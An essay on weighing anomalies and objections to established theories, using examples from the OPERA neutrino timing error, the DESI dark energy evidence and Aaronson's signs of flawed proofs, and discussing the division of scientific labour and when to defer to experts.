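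How far "elsewhere" extends is a matter of judgement. It could cover only the masses on one graph, or every search at a laboratory. Hooper counts more widely for the photon excess at 750 GeV, which vanished with more data. Treating one experiment as a confirmation of the other, he gets about 4.6 sigma, or a 5-in-a-million chance of such a coincidence. But physicists have run many thousands of searches at the same collider, and across 10,000 searches the chance of a coincidence like this somewhere is about 5%.

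Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, calls a universal 5 sigma rule a myth and doubts that experienced physicists apply it automatically. He notes that the threshold also gave crude protection against mistakes in modelling the detector. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*, proposed replacing it with thresholds that depend on how surprising a claim is, how much it would matter, how many places the search covered and how vulnerable it is to hidden errors. He suggested 3 sigma for a way of producing top quarks that the accepted theory already predicted, 5 for the Higgs boson, 7 for the particles predicted by supersymmetry, a speculative theory, and more than 8 for neutrinos that travel faster than light. He saw sense in the maxim, made famous by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary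 evidence", which in Bayesian terms means that a claim with a low prior needs a high likelihood ratio.

Graded thresholds are an improvement, but no number of sigma is enough on its own to decide whether to believe a result. Lyons suggested 4 sigma for an anomaly in the muon's magnetism, since that experiment measures a single quantity rather than searching many places for a signal. The muon discrepancy later reached 5.1 sigma and then mostly disappeared when theorists revised the prediction. The DAMA experiment in Italy has reported, at 8.9 sigma, a yearly rise and fall in its signal that its team attributes to dark matter. As Hooper says, very few physicists believe it, because other experiments that should have detected the same particles found nothing.

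A large sigma doesn't guarantee that the data favour the new hypothesis. In an example from Lyons, the old theory predicts 1 event and the new one predicts 10. Physicists observe 10, which is 5.2 sigma from the old theory and matches the new one. Once they have ten times as much data, the predictions become 10 and 100, and they have observed 31 events in total. That is still 5.3 sigma from the old theory, but it is so far from 100 that the data are now about 120 million times more likely under the old theory than under the new one. Neither theory fits well, so a sensible physicist would start to suspect a fault in the equipment.

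### Understated errors

All these probabilities assume that physicists have estimated their errors correctly. More data can't remove a systematic error, such as a thermometer always reading one degree too high, and physicists partly have to guess its size. Lyons notes that a 5 sigma result is really a 2.5 sigma result if its uncertainty is mostly systematic and was estimated at half its true size. The probability of getting the result by chance is then about 1 in 160 instead of 1 in 3.5 million.

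Underestimates like this are common. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared published measurements of physical constants with later, more precise ones. The later values fell outside the stated ranges much more often than they should have, so the physicists had been overconfident. For example, the recommended speed of light in 1941 was 299,776 kilometres per second, with a stated error of 4, but the modern value is about 16 higher.

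The problem also affects newer experiments. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021) cites David Bailey's work on how far repeated measurements of the same quantity differ. Most agree reasonably well, but some disagree badly. In a 2017 paper covering about 41,000 measurements in physics, medicine and other fields, Bailey reported that disagreements of 5 sigma were up to 100,000 times more common than a bell curve would predict.

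This evidence bears on Duhem's problem. Every reported anomaly depends on the auxiliary assumption that the stated errors are right, and stated errors haven't been right often enough to justify giving that assumption a probability anywhere near 0.9999997.

### Faster-than-light neutrinos

In 2011, one hidden fault, a loose cable, made neutrinos in the OPERA experiment appear to travel faster than light. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent the neutrinos 730 kilometres through the Earth to OPERA's detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive 57.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner. The combined statistical and systematic error was about 10 nanoseconds, so the anomaly was about 6 sigma.

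Physicists had good reasons to doubt OPERA's report of neutrinos traveling faster than light. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star reached Earth within hours of its light, after a journey of about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. Those neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so the result could still be right if only high-energy neutrinos exceeded the speed of light. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that such neutrinos should lose energy on the way by emitting pairs of electrons and positrons. Physicists using ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, looked for these pairs and found none.

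The OPERA team had spent months looking for a mistake. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, they published the result in September 2011 to invite scrutiny and independent measurements. One possible source of error was the shape of the beam. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in pulses 10,500 nanoseconds long. Nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino, so the team had to match the arrival times of about 15,000 neutrinos to the shape of the pulses. That autumn CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, and the roughly 20 neutrinos OPERA detected also arrived early.

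The repeat ruled out the pulses as the cause, but it used the same clock and the same cable. An optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to the underground clock. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, a paper they later corrected, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) report that they measured this signal's delay again in December 2011 and found it was 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. Someone had not screwed in a connector properly. Less light got through, so the electronics took longer to register each light pulse and the underground clock ran late, which made the neutrinos look early.

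Correcting the cable alone would have made the neutrinos appear to arrive about 15 nanoseconds later than light would. The team had also found that an oscillator in the clock ran slightly fast, which had partly hidden the effect of the cable. With both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the margin of error.

Physicists used old records of cosmic-ray muons that had passed through OPERA and then LVD, a detector 160 metres away, to find out when the cable fault began. The difference between the two detectors' clocks had jumped in August 2008 and jumped back when the team fixed the connector, so the fault had affected all the neutrino data.

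Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses. On average they arrived within 0.3 nanoseconds of the time expected for light, with errors of about 10 nanoseconds. ICARUS and OPERA used the same GPS link, so an error in it would have shifted both results. The disagreement had to come from something they did not share, such as the fibre that led to each detector. In June 2012 CERN announced that OPERA, ICARUS and two other experiments had all measured a speed consistent with that of light.

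Illustrative odds show why most physicists were right to doubt the result before anyone found the cable. Suppose the prior probability that neutrinos travel faster than light is 1 in 1,000,000, and that 1 experiment in 1,000 has a hidden timing fault of about this size. If either would make the observed result equally probable, then:

fault : faster than light = 1/1,000 : 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 : 1

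At 3 sigma, chance would have been a serious third possibility. At 6 sigma, chance would produce such a result only about once in a billion trials, so it can be ignored, but the fault is still 1,000 times likelier than the discovery. That ratio would be the same at 10 or 20 sigma, because the calculation does not use the number of sigma. *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (Lyons, 2014) uses the same case to warn against reversing a conditional probability, the mistake that many doctors made about the medical test.

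If a second experiment with independent errors had found the same early arrival, the probability of two hidden faults would be 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,000,000, so faster-than-light neutrinos and two faults would be about equally likely. A third such experiment would make faster-than-light neutrinos 1,000 times as likely as three faults. On these figures, no single experiment can provide a likelihood ratio above 1,000, however high its sigma, so extraordinary evidence has to come from several sources that are unlikely to share a mistake.

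OPERA's repeat with short pulses left the odds against faster-than-light neutrinos at 1,000 to 1, since the same loose connector would have distorted that result too. The ICARUS result raised the odds to about a million to one, because if neutrinos were faster than light, ICARUS would have missed this only if it had a hidden fault of its own.

The independence of experiments is easy to overestimate. Junk and Lyons describe the search for the Θ⁺, a supposed particle made of five quarks. Four experiments reported evidence for it in 2003, at 4 to 5 sigma, and six more soon agreed. Larger studies then found nothing, and physicists concluded that it does not exist. The teams had used different equipment, but several may have shared weaknesses, including estimating the background poorly and choosing which data to keep after seeing the result. If a fault in one experiment raises the chance of a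 matching fault in the next from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a second neutrino result would have left the odds at 100 to 1 against.

### Does dark energy change?

Cosmologists are now arguing about an anomaly they have not yet explained. Since 1998 they have known that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they call the cause dark energy. In the standard theory, ΛCDM, dark energy has the same density at all times. (Λ is Einstein's symbol for such a constant, and CDM stands for cold dark matter.) To test this, cosmologists usually let w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, change over time:

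w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe compared with today, so w₀ is the present value. If dark energy is constant, w₀ is −1 and wₐ is 0.

The evidence comes from three kinds of data. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, which serves as a ruler. The cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, fixes conditions at the start. Exploding stars called Type Ia supernovae have a known brightness, so they show how far away they are. Together, these data favour dark energy that is weakening, but how strongly depends on which collection of supernovae goes in:

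| Supernova collection | Significance in 2025 | Significance in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8 sigma | 3.0 sigma |
| Union3 | 3.8 sigma | 3.5 sigma |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2 sigma | 3.2 sigma |

The earlier figures come from *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026), and the later ones from *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which uses updated supernova collections and some additional DESI data. The biggest drop came after the Dark Energy Survey revised the brightness of its supernovae, which by itself lowered the result from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma (Wang, Wang and Zhang 2026, *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*). Wang, Wang and Zhang also tried five formulas for how w might change and got results from 2.1 to 3.7 sigma. Without any supernovae, the preference is only about 2 to 3 sigma, according to *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic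 oscillations* (2026).

Misjudged error bars don't seem to be the cause. *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) estimated the size of the errors and their correlation between surveys from the data, and the significance fell only from 3.15 to 3.07 sigma. But that method might miss a calibration mistake that shifts distances in one direction. It also found that the errors in Pantheon+ and Union3 are clearly correlated, probably because they share many supernovae, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments.

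Duhem's problem arises here too. After the first stars formed, free electrons scattered some of the microwave background. Cosmologists estimate how much from the light's polarisation across large areas of sky. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) leaves out those polarisation data and allows more scattering. The microwave background and DESI data then agree with constant dark energy, and even with supernova data added, the preference for changing dark energy is below 2 sigma. Anyone who defends ΛCDM this way still has to explain what is wrong with the polarisation measurements.

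Experts read this evidence differently. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans said she was "very convinced about the result". *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) still describes the evidence as convincing after the recalibration. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which adds microwave data from the South Pole Telescope, reports that the significance depends heavily on the data sets and that two of the three supernova collections now give less than 3 sigma.

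The method from the neutrino case helps show what the disagreement is about. The claim that dark energy changes is much less extraordinary than the claim that neutrinos travel faster than light, since nobody has a good explanation of why dark energy should be constant. Suppose its prior is 1 in 10, and the chance of a hidden error large enough to imitate it is 1 in 5. Suppose also that either would produce a signal this strong one time in ten, while chance alone would produce one about one time in 600. The probability that dark energy changes is then about 32%. If the chance of a hidden error is only 1 in 50, the probability is about 74%.

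These inputs are invented, but they show that two cosmologists can accept the same 3 sigma result and still disagree because they trust the calibrations to different degrees. One recalibration has already lowered the anomaly's significance by a full sigma, which favours the more cautious figure. It seems reasonable to take changing dark energy much more seriously than before DESI, but not yet to believe it. DESI has now recorded 47 million galaxies and quasars, up from the 14 million used for the 2025 result. The larger sample will reduce the random errors in DESI's own measurements, but it can't correct any errors in the supernova calibration.

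### What an objection needs

An anomaly is strong evidence against a theory when it is much more probable if the theory is false than if it is true. The critic therefore has to show that explanations compatible with the theory are improbable, by checking the instruments and other auxiliary assumptions separately and getting the same result from experiments that don't share them. A rival theory that predicts the anomaly also strengthens the objection a great deal, as the last row of Dorling's numbers shows.

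The rival must also keep what the old theory got right. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He chose that number to match the extra turning of Mercury's orbit, and better calculations of the Moon's motion soon ruled out his proposal. Einstein's theory had no such adjustable number. It gave almost exactly Newton's results for the other planets and predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919.

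An objection without new data can also be a good reason to lower one's confidence, if other people can check its reasoning. When Adams announced that Laplace had made a mistake about the Moon, several leading astronomers refused to believe him. The French astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay then did the calculation by a different method and got the same answer as Adams.

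## When an unlikely objection is still worth investigating

Most physicists who heard OPERA's report that neutrinos had arrived early thought a mistake was much more likely than a discovery, yet several teams spent months timing neutrinos again. It was consistent to doubt the result and still test it, because it takes much less evidence to justify investigating a claim than believing it.

### Believing and pursuing

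In 1977, Larry Laudan, who compiled the list of successful but abandoned theories, distinguished two contexts in which scientists judge ideas. In the context of acceptance, they ask which theory to treat "as if it were true", while in the context of pursuit they ask which ideas to work on. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) adopts the philosopher Peter Achinstein's definition of pursuit. Scientists pursue a hypothesis when they state it precisely, work out its consequences and test them. They can do all this without thinking the hypothesis probable.

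Many nineteenth-century chemists spent their careers developing John Dalton's theory that matter consists of atoms but, according to Whitt's *Theory Pursuit*, were reluctant or unwilling to accept it. If they had worked only on theories they already believed, they would have produced much less of the evidence that later persuaded people.

Some considerations are better reasons to pursue an idea than to believe it. An analogy with a successful theory is weak evidence that a new one is true, but it can suggest where to look. Nyrup argues in a doctoral thesis that even a hypothesis's power to explain many facts is mainly a reason to pursue it.

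Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought of scientific hypotheses as guesses, pointed out that there are far too many to test, and that each test costs time, energy and money. He therefore wanted an "economy of research". A simple version of it compares the expected gain from an investigation with its cost:

expected net gain = p × s × V − C

Investigating an objection is worthwhile if p is greater than C/(s × V), where p is the probability that the objection is right, s is the chance that the investigation would show this if it were, V is the value of finding out, and C is the value of the time and resources the investigation would use. Suppose that an investigation would take 100 hours, would recognise a right objection 80% of the time, and could save other scientists a million hours of misdirected work. The investigation is then worthwhile if the objection has more than a 1 in 8,000 chance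 of being right. A scientist could be 99.9% sure that the objection is wrong and still have good reason to spend the 100 hours.

The formula leaves out what people learn when an objection fails. The neutrino teams found a bad cable and a fast clock, and physicists studying the muon anomaly found a conflict between older experiments. Duerr and Fischer describe "no-lose theorems", arguments that a project will teach scientists something important whatever the result. Before 2012, for example, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

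This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can make V as large as they like by claiming that their idea would transform physics. But time spent on one idea can't be spent on others, so an objection also has to be a better use of time than the alternatives. Duerr and Fischer doubt that scientists can usually put numbers on such comparisons, and think scientists have to use informed judgement to weigh an idea's likely strengths and drawbacks.

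### A quick check before a careful reading

Suppose a scientist receives 1,000 objections to established theories, of which one is right. A quick check passes 90% of right objections and 5% of wrong ones.

| Stage | Right objections (average) | Wrong objections (average) | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 1 | 999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After the check | 0.9 | 50 | 1 in 57 |
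| After a second, independent check | 0.81 | 2.5 | 1 in 4 |

About 51 objections pass the first check. Carefully reading only those takes about a twentieth as much work as reading all 1,000, but misses the right one a tenth of the time. An objection that passes is still very probably wrong, but it is about 18 times as likely to be right as it was before the check.

The check also takes time. If it takes ten minutes and a careful reading takes ten hours, reading every objection would take 10,000 hours, while checking them all and reading only those that pass would take about 675. Reading everything would therefore take about 9,300 more hours and raise the chance of finding the right objection from 90% to 100%. That would make sense only if finding it were worth more than about 93,000 hours, or nearly 50 years of one person's work. Finding a flaw in the foundations of physics might be worth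 that much, but few objections are that important.

As with the medical test, a second check adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, for instance because both reject papers written in an unfamiliar style.

### Signs that a proof is wrong

In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how to decide, in ten minutes or less, whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. He wanted to avoid rejecting a genius without spending his life proofreading the work of cranks. He offered a list of warning signs, limited to those a reader can find in the text, because judging authors by their reputation risks elitism.

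Some of his signs concern presentation. One is that the authors did not use TeX, the typesetting program that most mathematicians use. He guessed that this sign would catch at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. If the other 40% passed, passing would multiply the odds that a proof is right by only about 2.5, even if every right proof used TeX. Passing is probably even weaker evidence today, since anyone can ask a chatbot to typeset a paper.

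The signs in the argument itself are more useful. One is that the method would also prove something stronger that may well be false. In a 3SAT puzzle, the solver has to set each of many variables to true or false so that every condition on a list is true, and each condition involves three variables. If P does not equal NP, no method solves all such puzzles quickly. People who claim to prove this often argue that there are exponentially many combinations and that ruling out each one takes time. But the same argument would apply to 2SAT puzzles, which have two variables in each condition, and computers solve those quickly. A reader who notices this knows that the proof is wrong without finding the faulty step.

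This kind of check also works on professional papers. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, announced a proof that P does not equal NP. Aaronson's follow-up, *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010), reports that experts found fatal flaws within days. One flaw was that the proof relied on the structure of the set of solutions, which can't by itself separate hard problems from much easier ones.

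Another of Aaronson's signs is that a proof conflicts with a known impossibility result that the paper doesn't mention. He once spent four months proving such a result, which later let him reject papers without reading them. A further sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He found this one the hardest to apply, though it is often decisive. He compared it to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then told by the driver, a friend, that you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs, but you are more likely to be in Chinatown.

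Competent readers can disagree about such a judgement. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a fast, correct method for deciding whether a number is prime. A commenter on Aaronson's post thought their paper showed three of the ten signs. Aaronson disagreed, because he saw in it a big new idea, a reason nobody had tried that idea before, and serious use of earlier number theory.

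Using many signs at once can also exclude good work. If each of ten signs wrongly flags 5% of correct papers, independently of the others, a reader who rejects every paper with at least one sign will reject about 40% of the correct ones. The essay *Negative and Positive Selection* calls this approach negative selection and warns that it can lose the best candidates. Aaronson said that a paper with some of his signs is not necessarily wrong.

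The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan would have done badly on several of these checks. In 1913, when he was a clerk in Madras, he sent G. H. Hardy in Cambridge pages of formulas with almost no proofs and little connection to recent work. Hardy took them seriously because he recognised some results, proved others with effort, and could not prove a few at all. A century later Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer in New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. His paper acknowledged the earlier work it built on and explained how it got past the point where others had been stuck, and a leading journal accepted it in about five weeks. Checks on content are therefore fairer to outsiders than checks on form, but an outsider who doesn't know what experts have already tried may still fail them.

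Readers are unlikely to notice when they reject a correct objection. In the screening example, someone who reread 50 of the 949 rejected objections would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding a correct one. The 90% in that example is therefore hard to measure.

### Why a community may need dissenters

Even if most scientists are right to ignore an unlikely theory, a scientific community may do better if a few of them work on it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument with a mathematical model in 1990. The following numbers illustrate it. Suppose that 100 scientists want to solve a problem, and that only one of two approaches can work. If n scientists use the conventional approach and m use the unlikely one, the chances of success are:

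conventional: 0.8 × n/(n + 10)

unlikely: 0.2 × m/(m + 10)

Each extra scientist adds less than the one before. If all 100 choose the conventional approach, they solve the problem 73% of the time. The best division is 70 to 30, which raises this to 85%.

If each scientist chooses the approach more likely to work, they will all choose the conventional one. Kitcher argued that less noble motives can help. Suppose scientists want credit, and everyone who used the successful approach shares it equally. Someone who joins the unlikely approach then has a smaller chance of success but fewer people to share the credit with. The scientists will settle with 86 on the conventional approach and 14 on the unlikely one, where no one gains by switching, and the community will succeed 83% of the time. In 2003 Michael Strevens argued that the custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery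 first also encourages a good division of labour.

Both models assume that scientists know how promising each approach is and how many others are working on it. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg showed in 2011 that the efficient division of labor can break down when scientists know only what some of their colleagues are doing. Real scientists also disagree about which approach is promising, so they may pursue different approaches even if they don't seek credit.

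Kevin Zollman studied how a scientific community can abandon a good idea after some unlucky results. One of his examples was the bacterial theory of ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, and most researchers lost interest in the theory until Marshall and Warren revived it. In Zollman's model, each scientist uses whichever treatment currently looks better, then updates their opinion using their own results and those of colleagues they hear from. If everyone hears about the same early failures, they may all stop using the better treatment, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

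Suppose that an old treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one for 60%, and that each of four laboratories tries the new one on ten patients. A laboratory that relies only on its own data has about a 17% chance of seeing fewer than five successes and giving up on the new treatment. The chance that all four give up is less than 1 in 1,000. If they pool their data, they all give up if fewer than 20 of the 40 patients recover, and the chance of that is about 7%. Sharing data makes each laboratory more likely to be right at first, but it also increases the chance that nobody will keep testing the better treatment.

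This result depends heavily on the model's parameter values. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) varied them in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that limiting communication helped only when a small group, small samples or a small difference between treatments made the problem hard. They called reducing contact between scientists "a robustly poor recommendation".

Sparse communication is only one way to keep several approaches alive. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many others, including stubbornness, also work by keeping a group from settling too soon. But too much diversity does harm. Zollman, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, warned that combining limited information with extreme opinions is worse than either alone, because the disagreement then lasts too long. Wu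 and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, similarly point out that mechanisms that keep scientists from neglecting an option can delay agreement on a successful theory. A minority that has found a better solution may also fail to spread it. In the model in *Challenging the Consensus*, small size and pressure to conform were major obstacles, while lack of trust mattered little.

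These models support the claim that somebody should usually keep testing an unlikely but important alternative. They don't show that scientists should hide results from one another, or that the people testing the alternative have to believe it. A funding agency could pay for a few such projects and ask that all the results be public.

### The case for deferring to experts

Someone deciding what to believe, rather than what to work on, can evaluate an objection personally or rely on experts. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Michael Huemer argues for relying on experts. If one instrument is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and you can use only one, you should use the more accurate one, even if the other is your own eyes. Experts know more about their subject than an ordinary person and have thought about it for longer. He concludes that you should accept their view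 if they agree and suspend judgement if they disagree, because you are unlikely to succeed where they have failed.

Huemer also argues that if an undergraduate who has taken a critical thinking course studies a philosophical dispute and reaches a conclusion, few people would adopt it just because the student did. But if the student's method isn't reliable enough for others to trust its results, it is hard to see why the student should trust them.

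A person could combine both methods by counting their own opinion along with the experts'. Huemer replies that the person's opinion should then count for less than a typical expert's, and that people are tempted to give their own more weight than that. But following the experts also takes some critical thinking, because a person has to decide who the experts are and whether they agree.

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers how a layperson could choose between experts who disagree. The layperson can compare how well they answer each other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualifications they have, whether they have a personal interest in the answer, and how often they have been right. Track records are especially useful because a layperson can often check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens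 on the predicted day.

Goldman warned against simply counting experts. If an expert is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the expert's opinion gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Three independent experts who agree give 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, but if two of them just repeat the first, the ratio stays at 4. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that opinions which aren't independent can still add evidence. For instance, a follower who is good at choosing whom to follow provides some. Still, a hundred followers of one person are much weaker evidence than a hundred people who examined the question separately.

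Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, argues for an even stronger form of deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He thinks your own opinion should count no more than that of any other equally capable and informed person. Suppose Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is just as good a judge and has the same evidence, says 40%. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. This works when people have the same evidence. If two people start at even odds and each reaches 80% from separate evidence, the combined evidence supports 16 to 1, or about 94%, so averaging would make them too cautious.

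Lewis asks people who think the experts are biased, "How are you better?" An amateur may have the same bias and less knowledge. He advises people who think they have new evidence to make it public, and to have less confidence in it if experts see it and aren't persuaded.

He acknowledges that because few epistemologists accept such strong modesty, a modest person apparently ought to reject it. He proposes making an exception for the rule of modesty itself, and concedes that this is inelegant.

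Lewis also recognises that science would stagnate if everyone deferred. He therefore separates what the evidence suggests "by my lights" from what he believes "all things considered". A physicist could give an objection a 70% chance of being right by her lights, lower that to 5% after considering her colleagues' views, and still spend the next year investigating it. Reporting the first figure also helps others, because anyone who averages opinions that have already been averaged with other people's will count some opinions twice.

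### The case against too much modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, criticized this kind of modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks people should ask whether anyone who could have found and used the right answer had a reason to. The stock market is very hard to beat because anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by correcting it. In many other institutions, decision-makers gain little from being right, or nobody can improve matters unless many others change at the same time.

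Yudkowsky's partner had severe winter depression that had not responded to the light boxes doctors recommend. He looked for studies of much brighter light and found none, so he filled their home with more than a hundred LED bulbs, and reported that this worked. He only needed to think that psychiatrists might never have tried something cheap that no company stood to profit from, not that he knew more about depression than they did. One recovery is weak evidence, and a small randomised trial in 2022 found that very bright room lighting and standard light boxes helped about equally. But the experiment was cheap and fairly safe, so it was worth trying even if it would probably fail.

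Lewis answers that the world is "not that mad". He thinks that even where incentives are bad, experts are usually more accurate than someone who relies on their own judgment instead. He also says the best contrarians he knows of are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. He gives no count to support this, but the ideas of someone with that record would be worth investigating, though not worth believing on their word alone.

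In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses. Half are false, and the other half are true and as important as relativity. He says the box would be the most valuable object in the world, and would still be very valuable if only one hypothesis in 1,000 were true. He thinks original thinkers are like this box. Isaac Newton looked for hidden codes in the Bible, but physicists could ignore that work and use his theory of gravity. Alexander therefore recommends reading people for their best ideas, even when some of their other ideas are bad.

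The box is useful only if someone can test what comes out of it. Mathematicians could quickly discard a false counterexample, but someone with no medical training can't tell a good theory of cancer from a bad one. Alexander accepts that people who can't judge should stick to conventional sources. One commenter on his essay regretted using the same argument to recommend a thinker who, in the commenter's view, misled and manipulated people. The commenter had come to value communities excluding unreliable people, because members can then build on one another's conclusions without checking everything. Alexander mostly agreed. He said that books such as Yudkowsky's take "the safety wheels off cognition", which helps capable people but also gives gullible people new ways to go wrong, and that gullible people can't tell they are gullible.

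### Whether people know when they are exceptions

In 2022 Nicholas Light and colleagues measured people's attitudes towards eight subjects on which scientists largely agree, how much they thought they knew, and how well they answered factual questions. According to Swordfisk (2022), in *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, study finds*, people further from the consensus generally rated their own knowledge higher but knew less. The researchers found this pattern for COVID-19 vaccines, for instance, but not for climate change, evolution or the Big Bang. Light suggested that people may not think much about what they know when an issue is tied to political or religious identity.

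*People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, however, links confidence to strong attitudes, whether positive or negative. In *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, a 2016 survey, people who thought they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists about genetically modified food and global warming, but people who actually knew more about global warming were less likely to agree that humans cause it.

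These studies describe averages among the public, so they don't show that any particular critic is ignorant. But they suggest that feeling well informed is a poor answer to Lewis's question. A better answer is a record of correct predictions, or an argument that experts accept once they see it.

### When deference fails

How much deference experts deserve depends on how they form and report their opinions. Their agreement is evidence for a theory to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the theory were false. If they all relied on one person or one data set, they might have agreed even if the theory were false.

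Agreement among scientists is weak evidence for a theory if they are punished for disagreeing. In the Soviet Union, Trofim Lysenko rejected the genetics that biologists elsewhere accepted and claimed that organisms could pass on characteristics acquired from their surroundings. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who opposed him, died in prison in 1943. In 1948 the government endorsed Lysenko's views, and biologists who taught genetics lost their posts. A survey of Soviet biologists the next year might well have met Peter Vickers's 95% threshold for scientific consensus, but it would have been almost worthless as evidence that Lysenko was right. Vickers's requirement that the community be international and diverse guards against this case, since geneticists in other countries were free to say that Lysenko was wrong.

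People can also defer to the wrong experts. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a bomb could be vastly more powerful than any existing one. Specialists in conventional explosives would probably have said no, while physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. Some questions may have no experts because nobody has studied them. Huemer adds that laypeople may do better on their own if they have good reason to think that bias has kept most experts from seriously examining the arguments, and that they are less biased than those experts.

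Many people with mistaken theories say that the experts are biased or afraid to speak. Lewis notes that most cranks have a story of persecution to explain why nobody accepts their ideas. The complaint deserves weight when there is evidence for it besides the rejection itself, such as firings, withheld data or a different verdict from experts who have nothing to fear. Even then, it mainly weakens the evidence for the accepted view, and the critic still has to provide evidence for the alternative.
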